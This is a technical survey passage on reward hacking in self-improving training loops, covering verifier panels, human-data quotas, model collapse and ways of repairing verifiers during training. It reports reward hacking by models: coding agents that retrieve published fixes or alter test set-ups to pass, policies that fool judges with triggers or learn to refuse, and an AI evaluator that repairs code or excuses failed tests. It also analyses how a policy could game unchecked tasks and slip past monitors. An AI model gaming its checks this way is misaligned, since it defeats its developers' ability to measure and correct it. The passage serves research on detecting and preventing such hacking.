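For advice and other open-ended work, trusted answers may not exist. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behavior, proposes scoring a policy with a panel of verifiers it never trained against. The developer scores the first and last checkpoints with both the training verifier and the panel, then divides the panel's gain by the training verifier's gain. If the training verifier's score rises from 40% to 70% and the panel's from 35% to 41%, the ratio is 6/30, or 0.2. A ratio of 1 means the panel's score rose as much as the training verifier's, and a negative ratio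 means the panel's score fell. The ratio is unreliable when the training verifier's gain is small, so the survey recommends reporting both gains as well.

A panel of held-out judges can confirm a gain that isn't real. In Zhou's experiment, the share of wrong answers accepted rose by 25.5 points with the policy's own judge, and by 8.8 and 15.4 points with the Llama and Gemma judges, which were not used in training. On wrong answers alone, the held-out judges therefore showed 0.35 and 0.60 of the increase that the policy's own judge showed, although the true gain was about zero. The experiment by Liu and colleagues gives a more extreme case. GPT-4.1's verdicts on creative writing ranked their 8-billion-parameter policy, which had learned to refuse requests, above OpenAI's o4-mini, even though the policy had never trained against GPT-4.1.

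A low or negative ratio is therefore a strong warning, but a high one is weak evidence of real progress. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used such a panel, made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to measure how hacking grew. The panel marked responses against the same criteria as the training judge. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge for medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% at the end.

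Running such a panel at every checkpoint takes a lot of resources, so the researchers also tried a measure that needs no judge. They showed the policy the criteria, sampled ten responses to each question, and calculated how likely the policy would have been to write them without seeing the criteria. This likelihood closely followed the panel's score in all four runs, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure therefore gives an early warning with fewer resources, but it provides no outside information about correctness.

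The panel could not detect faults in the criteria. The researchers compared the policy trained with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, to the untrained model on medical questions. The panel's three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the questions when given the criteria, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded a response for including something, so the policy learned to write longer answers with more claims, and more false ones.

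## Human-data quotas and document corpora

A developer can use a held-out test to decide when to stop training, but the model learns nothing from it. To ground a loop while it runs, the developer has to add outside material to the training. One way is to set a human-data quota, a minimum share of training tasks or labels that must come from people. Another is to use a document corpus, a large collection of existing text from which the model draws its questions and answers.

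### What a quota can govern

A rule such as "at least 20% human data" can mean several things, and each limits a different exploit.

| What people supply | What it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A Challenger's drift towards vague, long or repetitive questions | Any wrong answer the verifier accepts |
| Checked answers | Reward for wrong answers to those tasks | Reward for wrong answers to all other tasks |
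| A stored set, reused every round | Loss of the kinds of example in the set | Memorised answers, and kinds of task the set lacks |
| New examples every round | The same loss, and most memorisation | Exploits on the rest of the data |

Human-written tasks do little to prevent reward hacking without checked answers. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on majority votes using only questions from real mathematics competitions, and the model still ended up answering "1" to everything.

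The effect of a quota also depends on whether it counts examples or their weight in the update. Suppose a batch has 20 human questions and 80 synthetic ones, and the loop has picked synthetic questions that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. If the model always solves or always fails each of 15 human questions, their advantages are zero and only the other five affect the policy. GRPO scales the advantages on each remaining question to the same overall size, so the human share of the training signal is about 5/85, or 6%, instead of 20%. Giving human questions double weight in the update would raise it to 11%. The share also shrinks as the model learns to solve a stored set of human questions, even though the quota stays the same.

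### A few human examples in self-play

R-Few, which Yu, Liang and colleagues proposed in December 2025, adds human data to R-Zero's Challenger-Solver loop. The data come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 question-answer pairs mined from the web. R-Few uses a random 1% or 5% of this collection (about 2,300 or 11,600 examples).

Whenever the Challenger writes a question, its prompt contains zero to five human examples, chosen at random. The Solver then trains on a mixture of human and synthetic questions. The loop estimates the Solver's success rate on each question, keeps questions with rates between 0.3 and 0.7, and gives human questions double weight. The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full human collection.

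| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero, no human data | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few with 1% | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few with 5% | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner, full human set | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few with 5% of the human data beat General-Reasoner, which trained on all of it, but the lead comes from a single benchmark, the AMC competition problems, where R-Few scored 72.3 and General-Reasoner 64.8. Without AMC, their averages are 54.8 and 54.9, which is still a good result for R-Few with so little human data. On the smaller model, General-Reasoner was clearly ahead.

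The human examples' share of the gain over R-Zero is harder to determine. On the larger model, R-Few averaged 71.0 on the five mathematics benchmarks, against 67.6 for R-Zero. Its average fell to 69.1 without either the selection by difficulty or the short warm-up that taught the Challenger to follow its instructions, and to 68.0 when the Challenger did not train. None of these tests removed the human data and kept everything else. The best evidence that the data mattered is that increasing the amount from 1% to 5%, with nothing else changed, added 1.6 points on the larger model and 0.8 on the smaller one.

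The double weight may have had little effect, because the paper applies it to the reward and GRPO's normalisation cancels that rescaling. The weight would have its full effect only if it multiplied the question's contribution to the update.

Besides keeping the Challenger's questions from growing longer, human examples from one subject tended to help most in that subject, so a developer can steer the loop by choosing them. Human examples also widened the range of tasks in tests by Yu, Mou and colleagues. Models working unaided produced at most about 12 distinct kinds of task, while prompts that drew on the whole human collection, which had 20 kinds, produced 29. Expanding from a few examples at a time kept the variety close to that of the collection.

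None of this changes how the loop grades the Solver's answers. In R-Few, synthetic questions still carry majority-vote labels, so the Solver can still be rewarded for wrong answers even when the questions are clear, varied and well chosen. Better questions may make the majority vote right more often, but nothing in the loop detects when it is wrong.

### Answers taken from documents

*SPICE*, which researchers at Meta published in October 2025, replaces the vote with an answer taken from a document. One model plays both roles. As Challenger, it reads a passage and writes a question and an answer drawn from the text. As Solver, it answers the question without seeing the passage, and a program compares its answer with the Challenger's. The corpus had 20,000 documents on mathematics and general subjects, without questions or labels.

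In SPICE, the passage hidden from the Solver may contain information that the Solver lacks. If the passage contradicts an error that the Challenger and Solver share, it can correct that error. R-Zero's Challenger cannot do this because it has the same information as the Solver.

SPICE raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average over 11 benchmarks from 35.8 to 43.9 with the corpus and to 40.7 without it. The main results give a slightly higher figure, 44.9, for the same model. Across four models, SPICE scored 2.4 to 5.4 points higher than R-Zero. Removing the corpus also removed both the varied topics and the answers drawn from the text, so the test cannot show which helped more.

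In R-Few, the choice of documents mattered as much as the choice of human examples. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 53.4 on mathematics and 29.8 on general reasoning with mathematical documents alone, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with general documents alone.

The main weakness is that the model itself extracts the answer. The extracted figure is guaranteed to appear in the text, but not to answer the question. One passage in the paper gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger asked for the Moon's diameter. Later, it invented a planet whose moon produces perfect eclipses and asked how far the planet was from its star. It marked the Earth's distance from the Sun as correct. That was the closest of the four options to the true answer, but only because the Challenger had chosen a suitable orbit for the moon.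 If it had chosen the orbit incorrectly, the program would have rewarded the wrong option.

The Challenger's reward discourages some of these mistakes but not all of them. For a correctly formatted question, it is

exp(−(v − 0.25)²/0.02)

where v is the variance of the Solver's marks, each 1 for a match with the Challenger's answer and 0 otherwise. The reward is highest when half the answers match. If the Challenger extracts a wrong number for an open question, the Solver will seldom produce the same number, v will be close to zero and the reward will be about 0.04. Multiple choice is less safe. Suppose a question makes no sense without the passage, so that the Solver guesses among four options. Eight guesses then earn the Challenger 0.68 on average, compared with 0.91 for a clear question that the Solver gets right half the time. The instructions tell the Challenger to write questions that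 someone could answer without the document, but the reward does not check this.

A corpus is also less independent if the policy or a similar model wrote its documents, because they may repeat the policy's mistakes. Documents can supply facts and worked results, but not a reference answer to a request for a new story or for advice about a particular person's situation.

In the comparison by Yu, Liang and colleagues, SPICE averaged 51.4 on the smaller Qwen model and 55.4 on the larger one, close to R-Few's scores with 1% to 5% of the human data. They took SPICE's scores from the SPICE paper, so small differences mean little. Still, ordinary documents seem to help such a loop about as much as several thousand human questions with answers.

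### Training on model output

A separate line of research concerns how much human data a model needs when it trains repeatedly on its own output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models that learn to imitate a dataset, then generate the training data for the next model. They define model collapse as the gradual loss of the original distribution, beginning with rare cases. Unlike collapse under a voting reward, this loss does not require optimising a score, because chance and imperfect learning are enough to cause it.

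Suppose one question in 1,000 in the original data is about knots, and each generation trains on 1,000 questions written by the previous one. The chance that the first set of generated questions contains none about knots is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If it contains none, a model that copies the frequencies exactly will never write one again. Over many generations, rare kinds of question disappear one after another until only one kind remains.

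Shumailov and colleagues describe the data for the next generation as a mixture:

next data = α · model output + β · previous data + γ · original data

where the three shares add up to 1. A simplified version shows what a fixed human share does. Suppose 30% of human questions are about geometry, and each round of training moves the model's share e percentage points further from that figure. If a fraction h of the next training set comes from people, the human part has no deviation and dilutes the rest. The model's deviation m then follows

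m(next) = (1 − h) · m + e

With no human data, the deviation grows by e every round without limit. With any positive human-data share h, it levels off at e/h. If e is 1 point, the deviation after 20 rounds is 20 points with no human data and 8.8 points with a 10% share. The limit is 10 points for a 10% share, 5 for a 20% share, and 2 for a 50% share.

Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model on its own continuations of encyclopedia text. Performance fell when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% in each generation. The run that kept 10% also trained for twice as many passes, which may explain part of the difference.

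A fixed share is not the only way to limit drift. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the old data each round with keeping everything and adding to it. For linear regression with equal amounts of data per round, the error after n rounds is

replacing: n times the first round's error

accumulating: (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) times the first round's error

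The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, because the data added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, and squaring the error turns this into 1/i². After ten rounds, replacing the data gives 10 times the original error, while accumulating it gives 1.55 times, even though the original data is by then only a tenth of the set.

Language models with up to 125 million parameters followed the same pattern. Their error on new text rose when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, and stayed level or fell when the output was added to it. Image models got worse in both cases, though much more slowly when data accumulated. The "real" data in the language experiment were children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the models' stability depended on a fixed source outside the loop and not on human authorship.

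Alemohammad and colleagues had reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2023. Rice University's *Breaking MAD* describes the three loops they tested. One used only synthetic data, one mixed synthetic data with a fixed set of real data, and one included fresh real data in every generation. According to *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024), only the last avoided degradation. The disagreement is smaller than it looks because, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out, Alemohammad's team mostly drew a set of constant size from the newest model each time and did not accumulate the older output.

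The same protection is hard to apply in reinforcement learning, because algorithms such as GRPO train on new responses from the current policy and then discard them. Earlier, better responses therefore do not build up in the data.

### How large the share has to be

Studies differ widely on how much real data is needed to prevent collapse. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a model remaining stable when 90% of each round's data are fresh. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) reports that performance held up over one to three rounds with 10% to 20% synthetic data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues, from an analysis of normal distributions, that even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse persists even when real and synthetic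 data are mixed.

Some of this conflict is about what counts as success. In the simple recursion, a 1% share of human data limits the drift, which would otherwise grow without limit. But that limit is 100 times the error of a single round, which may be far too much for practical use.

The required share also depends on whether the loop exaggerates its own errors. Suppose each round multiplies the existing deviation by k before adding the new error:

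m(next) = (1 − h) · k · m + e

The deviation now stays bounded only if (1 − h) · k is below 1, so the human share h must exceed 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 20% for k = 1.25, 50% for k = 2 and 90% for k = 10.

The share of human data a loop needs depends, for example, on sampling temperature. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre et al., 2026) analyses a loop in which a model chooses among n possible outcomes. A temperature T below 1 makes common outcomes more common still. If people choose all outcomes equally often, the paper's equation implies that, without human data, each round multiplies small deviations by 1/T, so the human share has to exceed 1 − T to stop them growing. At T = 0.8 the loop needs more than 20% human data, and at T = 0.5 more than 50%.

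Marchi and colleagues also prove a general guarantee that requires far more human data. The amount depends on the temperature, the training error and the probability of the rarest outcome, δ. With a temperature of 1 and almost perfect training, the guarantee requires about 2/δ² human examples for each synthetic one, or 200 for ten equally likely outcomes and 20,000 for a hundred. This ratio is sufficient but not necessary, although they describe it as a minimum. At the same temperature with no training error, their equation returns to the human distribution with any positive share of human data. The result is more useful for showing that protecting rarer outcomes takes more human data, and that the amount grows quickly with their rarity.

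A percentage from one of these studies therefore cannot serve as a rule for another loop, because the human share needed depends on the number of rounds, the treatment of old data, the temperature, the accuracy of training and the rarity of the cases that matter. In a self-improvement loop, it also depends on how reward selects the data. If a verifier always accepts a rare exploit, one full round of optimisation with β = 1 can multiply the exploit's probability by up to 2.7. By the formula for k, preventing that growth would take a human share of more than 63%. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is up to 22,000, and practically all the data would have to be human.

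### Why a quota does not repair the verifier

A simple comparison of rewards leads to the same problem. Suppose a fraction h of the tasks have trusted answers, and a judge marks the rest. The policy solves a share a of all tasks honestly, and the judge recognises its right answers and rejects its honest mistakes. A certain trigger, such as a single bracket, fools the judge on a fraction f of the tasks it marks. Writing the trigger every time earns (1 − h) · f on average, while an honest attempt earns a. The trigger stops paying only when

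h > 1 − a/f

If the policy solves 20% of the tasks and the trigger works 60% of the time, people have to check more than 67% of the tasks for honest work to earn more reward than the trigger. With a 20% quota, the trigger earns an average reward of 0.48, while honest work earns 0.20.

This calculation assumes that the policy behaves the same way on both kinds of task. If it can tell them apart, for instance because human questions are shorter or formatted differently, it can actually solve the human tasks and use the trigger on the rest. In that case, no quota below 100% removes the incentive to use the trigger. To make this harder, a developer can mix the two kinds in one format and choose at random which tasks people check.

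*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a 20% quota directly. They trained three Qwen3 base models on the DAPO mathematics problems, using true answers for some problems and majority votes for others. The table gives average scores on six sets of competition problems.

| Labels used in training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
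| True answers for a random 20%, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True answers for the most misleading 20%, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE (20% true answers, some votes, the rest dropped) | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True answers for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Supplying true answers for a random fifth of the problems made almost no difference, and training still collapsed. Training on that fifth alone gave better results than also including the other problems with their voted answers. Wrong votes caused the collapse, since training was stable when the researchers removed only the problems with wrong votes. The runs covered about 35,000 questions, far more than the 5,000 to 10,000 over which voting alone had worked well in other experiments.

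The third row of the table shows that the choice of problems matters too. To find the most misleading votes, Wang and colleagues calculated the advantages each response would get from the true answer and from the vote, then measured the distance between the two sets. The distance is 0 when the vote is correct. If five of eight responses share a wrong answer and two of the others are right, it is 5.3. If none is right, it is 2.8, because the model would learn nothing from the true answer. A human label therefore helps most when some responses are right but a wrong answer wins the vote.

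A developer cannot compute this distance without knowing the answers, so CARE trains small classifiers to predict it from signals such as the length of the responses and how much they agree. The classifiers learn from the labels people have supplied so far. The loop keeps the votes that look most reliable, asks people about the problems where a label seems most valuable, and drops the rest. CARE beat even the run in the third row that chose problems perfectly, because that run still trained on its other wrong votes.

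Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, found much the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Trained on 1,000 labelled problems, the model averaged 39.4 on competition mathematics. Adding 3,000 problems labelled by majority vote left the average at 39.2, and confidence rewards raised it to 40.0 at most. With 1,000 majority-voted problems from other subjects, the mathematics score fell to 35.2.

Their remedy uses the labelled problems to decide which votes to trust. During training, the loop records how the success rate on each labelled problem changes. For each unlabelled problem, it records the rate of agreement with the vote, and it trains on the problem only if the two curves have a similar shape. With this filter, 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems gave a score of 42.6, close to the 43.1 from 4,000 labelled problems. With 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled problems, the score was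 45.6, compared with 45.5 from 45,000 labelled problems.

The filter works because similar curves usually go with correct votes. Accuracy was more than 40 points higher in the tenth of unlabelled problems with the most similar curves than in the tenth with the least similar. But a rising curve shows only that the model is becoming more consistent. If agreement on a wrong answer climbs from 30% to 50% to 70% while success on the labelled problems does the same, the filter will accept that answer too.

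## Repairing the verifier during training

Adding human data reduces an exploit's share of the training signal, but the verifier still rewards the exploit in the examples it scores. Developers can instead revise the verifier during training. They usually have to do this more than once, because a policy that can no longer use one exploit may find another.

### How a policy outgrows its verifier

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes verifier repair as a cycle. At first, the verifier's rewards improve the policy. Later, the policy either exploits the verifier or earns nearly the maximum reward, and either way the rewards stop being useful until someone revises the verifier.

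The team assesses verifiers on scalability, faithfulness and robustness. A verifier is scalable if it is cheap enough to use throughout training, faithful to the extent that it measures what the user wants, and robust if its verdicts stay reliable on unusual responses and when a stronger policy optimizes against it. The team thinks most verifiers meet only two of these criteria. Test suites are scalable and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. Language-model judges are scalable and faithful but easy to exploit, and human experts are faithful and robust but too expensive.

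The team calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, citing Skalse and colleagues. This claim goes further than the cited theorem, which does not establish whether training would reach a worse policy.

The evidence from coding agents is more direct. Before training, the team removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the fix, and cut off network access for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed the agent's logs for other shortcuts. The agent passed the tests in 60.0% of all attempts, but in only 56.6% of those where it searched the project's history and 41.5% of those where it altered the test set-up, so these familiar shortcuts no longer helped. But in 4.3% of attempts it retrieved the published solution, and 72.3% of those passed. Some of that advantage may come from easier tasks, whose solutions may also be easier to find.

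In a training run without further safeguards, a growing share of the passing attempts relied on such shortcuts. Many attempts still passed the tests, but the number that passed without shortcuts fell sharply late in the run.

A reviewer can easily miss an exploit until it has spread. Suppose an exploit appears in 0.1% of responses, its odds triple between reviews, and each review covers 100 random responses. The chance of seeing it is about 10% at the first review, 26% at the second, 59% at the third and 93% at the fourth, when it appears in 2.6% of responses.

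### Repairs for coding agents

The Qwen team added a monitor that searches the full record of each attempt for known shortcuts, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, and reduces the reward when it finds one. Periodically, an AI reviewer inspects recent attempts, mainly those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new, recurring shortcut, the team adds it to the monitor's list.

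The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench. The first row is the sum of the other two.

| Share of tasks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
| Passed without a known shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

The pass rate fell by about 8 percentage points, but passes without a known shortcut rose by 20. The second figure depends on how the monitor classified attempts, and the policy had trained to avoid triggering that monitor. A shortcut missing from the list would count as an honest solution. Testing both policies without network access would give better evidence, because neither could then download a solution. The team also did not compare the updated list with a fixed one, so the results support monitoring in general more than repeatedly revising the list.

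Two other repairs changed the verifier's inputs. The first was an AI judge that inspected each programming task before training and rejected those with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. One task consisted only of the words "do-while loop", but its tests also required an unrelated operator. Another required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The judge was better at recognising clear instructions than at recognising tests that matched them. Training on the accepted tasks improved results on two benchmarks and made little difference on a third.

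The second repair was for web pages. When judges saw only the code and screenshots, the policy learned to write longer and longer code, which raised its marks. The team replaced them with a judge that marks the code along with recordings of the page in use. To make the recordings, a model plans clicks and other actions, and a browser carries them out. Code length then stayed stable, and the policy's test scores were higher.

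### Attacking a rubric before training on it

The Qwen team mostly repaired verifiers after a policy had exploited them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, have the loop attack its own reward first. Their method, RRI, is for open-ended professional work such as medical advice. A language model writes both the tasks and the rubrics, which are lists of criteria that add or subtract points. The loop works as follows:

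1. **Generate.** A model called the proposer writes a clinician's request, retrieves medical texts about it, and uses them to write the full task and its rubric.
2. **Attack.** An adversary sees the rubric and writes an answer that scores as high as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric.
3. **Compare.** A judge scores both answers. The rubric passes if the honest answer leads by at least 0.20, where 1 is normally full marks.
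4. **Repair.** Otherwise, the model rewrites the task and rubric, and the adversary attacks again. The loop keeps a rewrite only if it reduces the adversary's lead, and stops after two rounds.
5. **Train.** The solver, which is the policy in this loop, writes eight answers to each task and trains on their scores with GRPO. The loop uses any exploits it finds among these answers to add criteria to the rubric.
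6. **Revise the instructions.** Another model reads the exploits and repairs, then rewrites the proposer's instructions for future tasks.

Step 4 rarely produces a rubric that the adversary cannot beat. In one run, the adversary initially outscored the honest answer on 2,796 rubrics, by 0.43 on average. Rewriting those rubrics cut its average lead to 0.01, but the honest answer reached the required margin on only 22% of these tasks. The loop still trains on the rest because discarding them would make the tasks less varied.

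The repairs in step 5 also tend to be partial. One task asked for a teaching summary about collarbone injuries in adolescents. The exploit, an answer that covered the expected topics in general terms, earned all 19 points, while a better answer earned about 9. The repair added a 6-point criterion for stating how often one type of dislocation presses on structures in the chest. Only the better answer met it. If nothing else changed, the scores went from 19/19 and about 9/19 to 19/25 and about 15/25, so the exploit still led by 0.16, down from 0.53. When the adversary attacked the repaired rubrics, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases.

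Dai and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians. The baseline trained on generated tasks and rubrics with no repairs. Scores are out of 100 and adjusted for length.

| Solver and judge | Untrained | Baseline | RRI | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters, GPT-5.5 as judge | 32.9 | 42.4 | 53.3 | 10.9 |
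| 27 billion parameters, GPT-5.5 as judge | 37.4 | 39.2 | 51.6 | 12.4 |
| 9 billion, with a frozen copy in every other role | 34.8 | 41.8 | 52.1 | 10.3 |
| The same, without retrieval | 24.4 | 38.1 | 42.1 | 4.0 |

This is a good test because the loop did not train on the physicians' rubrics, though it did receive some summary statistics about the benchmark, such as how many criteria a task usually has. When GPT-5.4 regraded the same answers, the gains were 11.6, 11.3, 12.3 and 6.2 points, so they did not depend on the judge used in training. The larger model also improved by 6.6 points on finance and law tasks and by 8.0 on a set of science and business reports, compared with 1.2 and 4.7 for the baseline.

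Most of the improvement came from revising the proposer's instructions. In the first setting, a version of RRI without the adversary scored 50.6, so the adversary accounted for only 2.7 points of the 10.9-point improvement. Each version was run once, so some of that difference could be due to chance.

### Who decides that an answer is an exploit

RRI identifies exploits without a person or an answer key. In the attack before training, the loop treats the adversary's answer as the worse one because the adversary is instructed not to supply anything that requires medical knowledge. During training, a language model sorts the solver's answers into groups by quality without seeing the rubric. The loop treats the highest-scoring answer as an exploit of the rubric if it is outside the best group and scores at least 0.15 higher than at least one answer in that group.

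Dai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 12,147 of these cases from medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In 33%, the answer contained wrong or unsafe content that no criterion penalised. In 29%, a criterion was ambiguous, and in 14%, a criterion was wrong or too narrow. Another 17% were false alarms, in which the supposed exploit was no worse than the other answer and the rubric had not failed. The share of false alarms rose from 19% in the first half of the finance and law run to 30% in the second, as the loop removed easier faults. The auditor can make mistakes too, but this rise would mean that later repairs have fewer real faults to correct.

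The largest category also shows a limit of the first attack. The adversary's instructions forbid it to invent anything, so it searches for empty answers rather than convincing false ones. The loop encounters convincing false answers only when the solver produces them, and then relies on a model to detect that they are false.

### Where outside information enters

Other methods give the verifier information that its own judgments do not contain. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) use reference solutions, because a model that overlooks a mistake in a proof or calculation can often find it when shown a correct solution. They run the same model on each attempt with and without the reference solution, and train it to give the same feedback without the reference as it gives with it. Once trained, the verifier works without references.

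In the test, the verifier criticises a solution and the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained verifier, the marks rose from round to round while accuracy stalled. On difficult mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B reached 20.6% accuracy with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with the trained one. On science questions that the model had never solved in the initial trials, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0%.

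Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator with the verifier's feedback, but took the reward from the answer key, so the generator could not increase its reward by convincing the verifier. On the difficult problems, the generator's accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. Across all the test problems, first-attempt accuracy was nearly the same when the training feedback came from an untrained copy of the generator (29.8%) as when it came from the trained verifier (31.2%). Training with the untrained copy used no reference solutions, but it still relied on correct final answers, so it was not a closed loop.

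DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025) uses human ratings instead. A verifier rewarded only for correct verdicts can receive full reward for rejecting a flawed proof, even if the error it cites doesn't exist. According to Wu and Raghunathan, DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, on human ratings of criticisms and used it to reward the verifier for good criticisms. Wu and Raghunathan tried a similar method, using GPT-5.2 because they had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, and found that it had little effect. This may be due more to the substitute model than to the method.

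*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets a critic choose what to check and an external validator decide whether the critic is right. In one task, the generator writes a short biography and the critic picks a claim that is probably false. The validator compares that claim with Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns the reward; otherwise the generator does.

The method relies on a biography being fully correct only if its most doubtful claim is correct. If 5 of 20 claims are false, a critic that picks one claim at random exposes an error 25% of the time, so the generator earns a false reward the other 75% of the time. A perfect critic would expose an error every time with a single check. With this method, Qwen3-8B's share of correct claims rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every claim gave 86.7% and took 5.7 times as many checks.

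Both the validator and continued training of the critic mattered. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, a smaller model ended slightly below its starting level. With a frozen critic, that model made fewer errors mainly by writing fewer facts. In programming, the critic proposes test cases. The share of those tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% within three rounds when the critic was frozen, but stayed above 39% when the critic trained along with the generator.

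*RecurSE* (2026) uses no outside labels in its reward. A judge grades responses against a rubric, and a copy of the judge, updated along with it, checks the judge's reasoning. The researchers found that this updated checker worked better than a frozen or external one. They accept that such training can improve a judge only up to a point, so they track the accuracy of both the judge and its checker on validation data to decide when to stop training. Measuring accuracy requires trusted labels, so outside information still determines which version of the judge they keep.

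| Method | Outside information | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's monitor | Project tests and a record of the agent's actions | Shortcuts that the reviewer does not recognise |
| RRI | Retrieved texts, and a stronger judge in some runs | Mistakes that the answers and the judge share |
| Self-trained verification | Reference solutions | Kinds of mistake that the training problems lack |
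| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Human ratings of criticisms | Mistakes in the ratings, and criticisms unlike the rated ones |
| RLAC | Wikipedia or a program that runs tests | Mistakes that the critic never proposes |
| RecurSE | Validation data, used to choose when to stop | Mistakes that the judge and its copy share |

### Mistakes that every model in the loop shares

The RRI run with a frozen 9-billion-parameter model in every role except the solver's is the best evidence that a loop can repair its own reward. The model wrote poor rubrics, but it could improve them after seeing an answer that exploited them. This is another case where checking is easier than producing. The retrieved texts probably helped too, since the gain was much smaller without them. In that setting, RRI scored 53.1 on tasks of ordinary difficulty, compared with 57.9 for the baseline.

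The rule for accepting repairs during training determines which errors the loop can correct. Suppose a rubric has P positive points, the exploit earns E and the better answer earns H. A new criterion that adds w points changes the exploit's lead from (E − H)/P to

(E − H + w·(a − b)) / (P + w)

where a is 1 if the judge finds that the exploit meets the criterion and 0 if not, and b is the same for the better answer. The lead turns in favor of the better answer only if b is 1 and a is 0. A criterion that penalises a mistake likewise helps only if the exploit makes the mistake and the better answer avoids it. The loop therefore discards every criterion that treats the two answers alike.

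If both answers contain the same mistake, the loop rejects any criterion aimed at it, because the criterion penalises both answers. In one legal task, both answers relied on the same invented state law, so the loop would have rejected a criterion penalising it even if the judge had known that the law did not exist. More attacks would help only if one of them led to an answer without the mistake.

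The rule also tests only whether a criterion separates the answers, not whether it is true. About four-fifths of the criteria accepted in one run rewarded a statement that the better answer had made. If that statement is false and the judge does not detect the error, the repair trains the solver to repeat the statement. Faulty criteria also came from the proposer. In a finance task, the rubric used an outdated tax rate, so an answer with the current rate lost marks. On the science and business tasks, such faults rose from 28% of cases in the first half of training to 35% in the second.

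Using judges from several developers, or making a judge write its own answer before grading, helps only if at least one judge does not make the same mistake. A current tax table would correct the rate even if every model had it wrong, provided that the loop retrieved the table and gave it priority over the rubric.

### Checking that a revision helped

A revision can also make a verifier worse. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team developed an AI evaluator that grades whole software projects, and compared its grades with the results of the original projects' tests. The first evaluator often read the code without running it. After the team told it to run tests, it sometimes repaired the code before grading it, or excused failed tests.

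The team rewrote the evaluator's instructions several times. The evaluator chose among up to four versions of each project, and it picked the one that did best on the tests 57.9% of the time under the first revision and 67.4% under the fourth. The fifth revision added more detailed rules and prohibitions, and the figure fell to 59.6%, so the team kept the fourth. Without the original tests, the team would have had little reason to suspect that the stricter instructions were worse.
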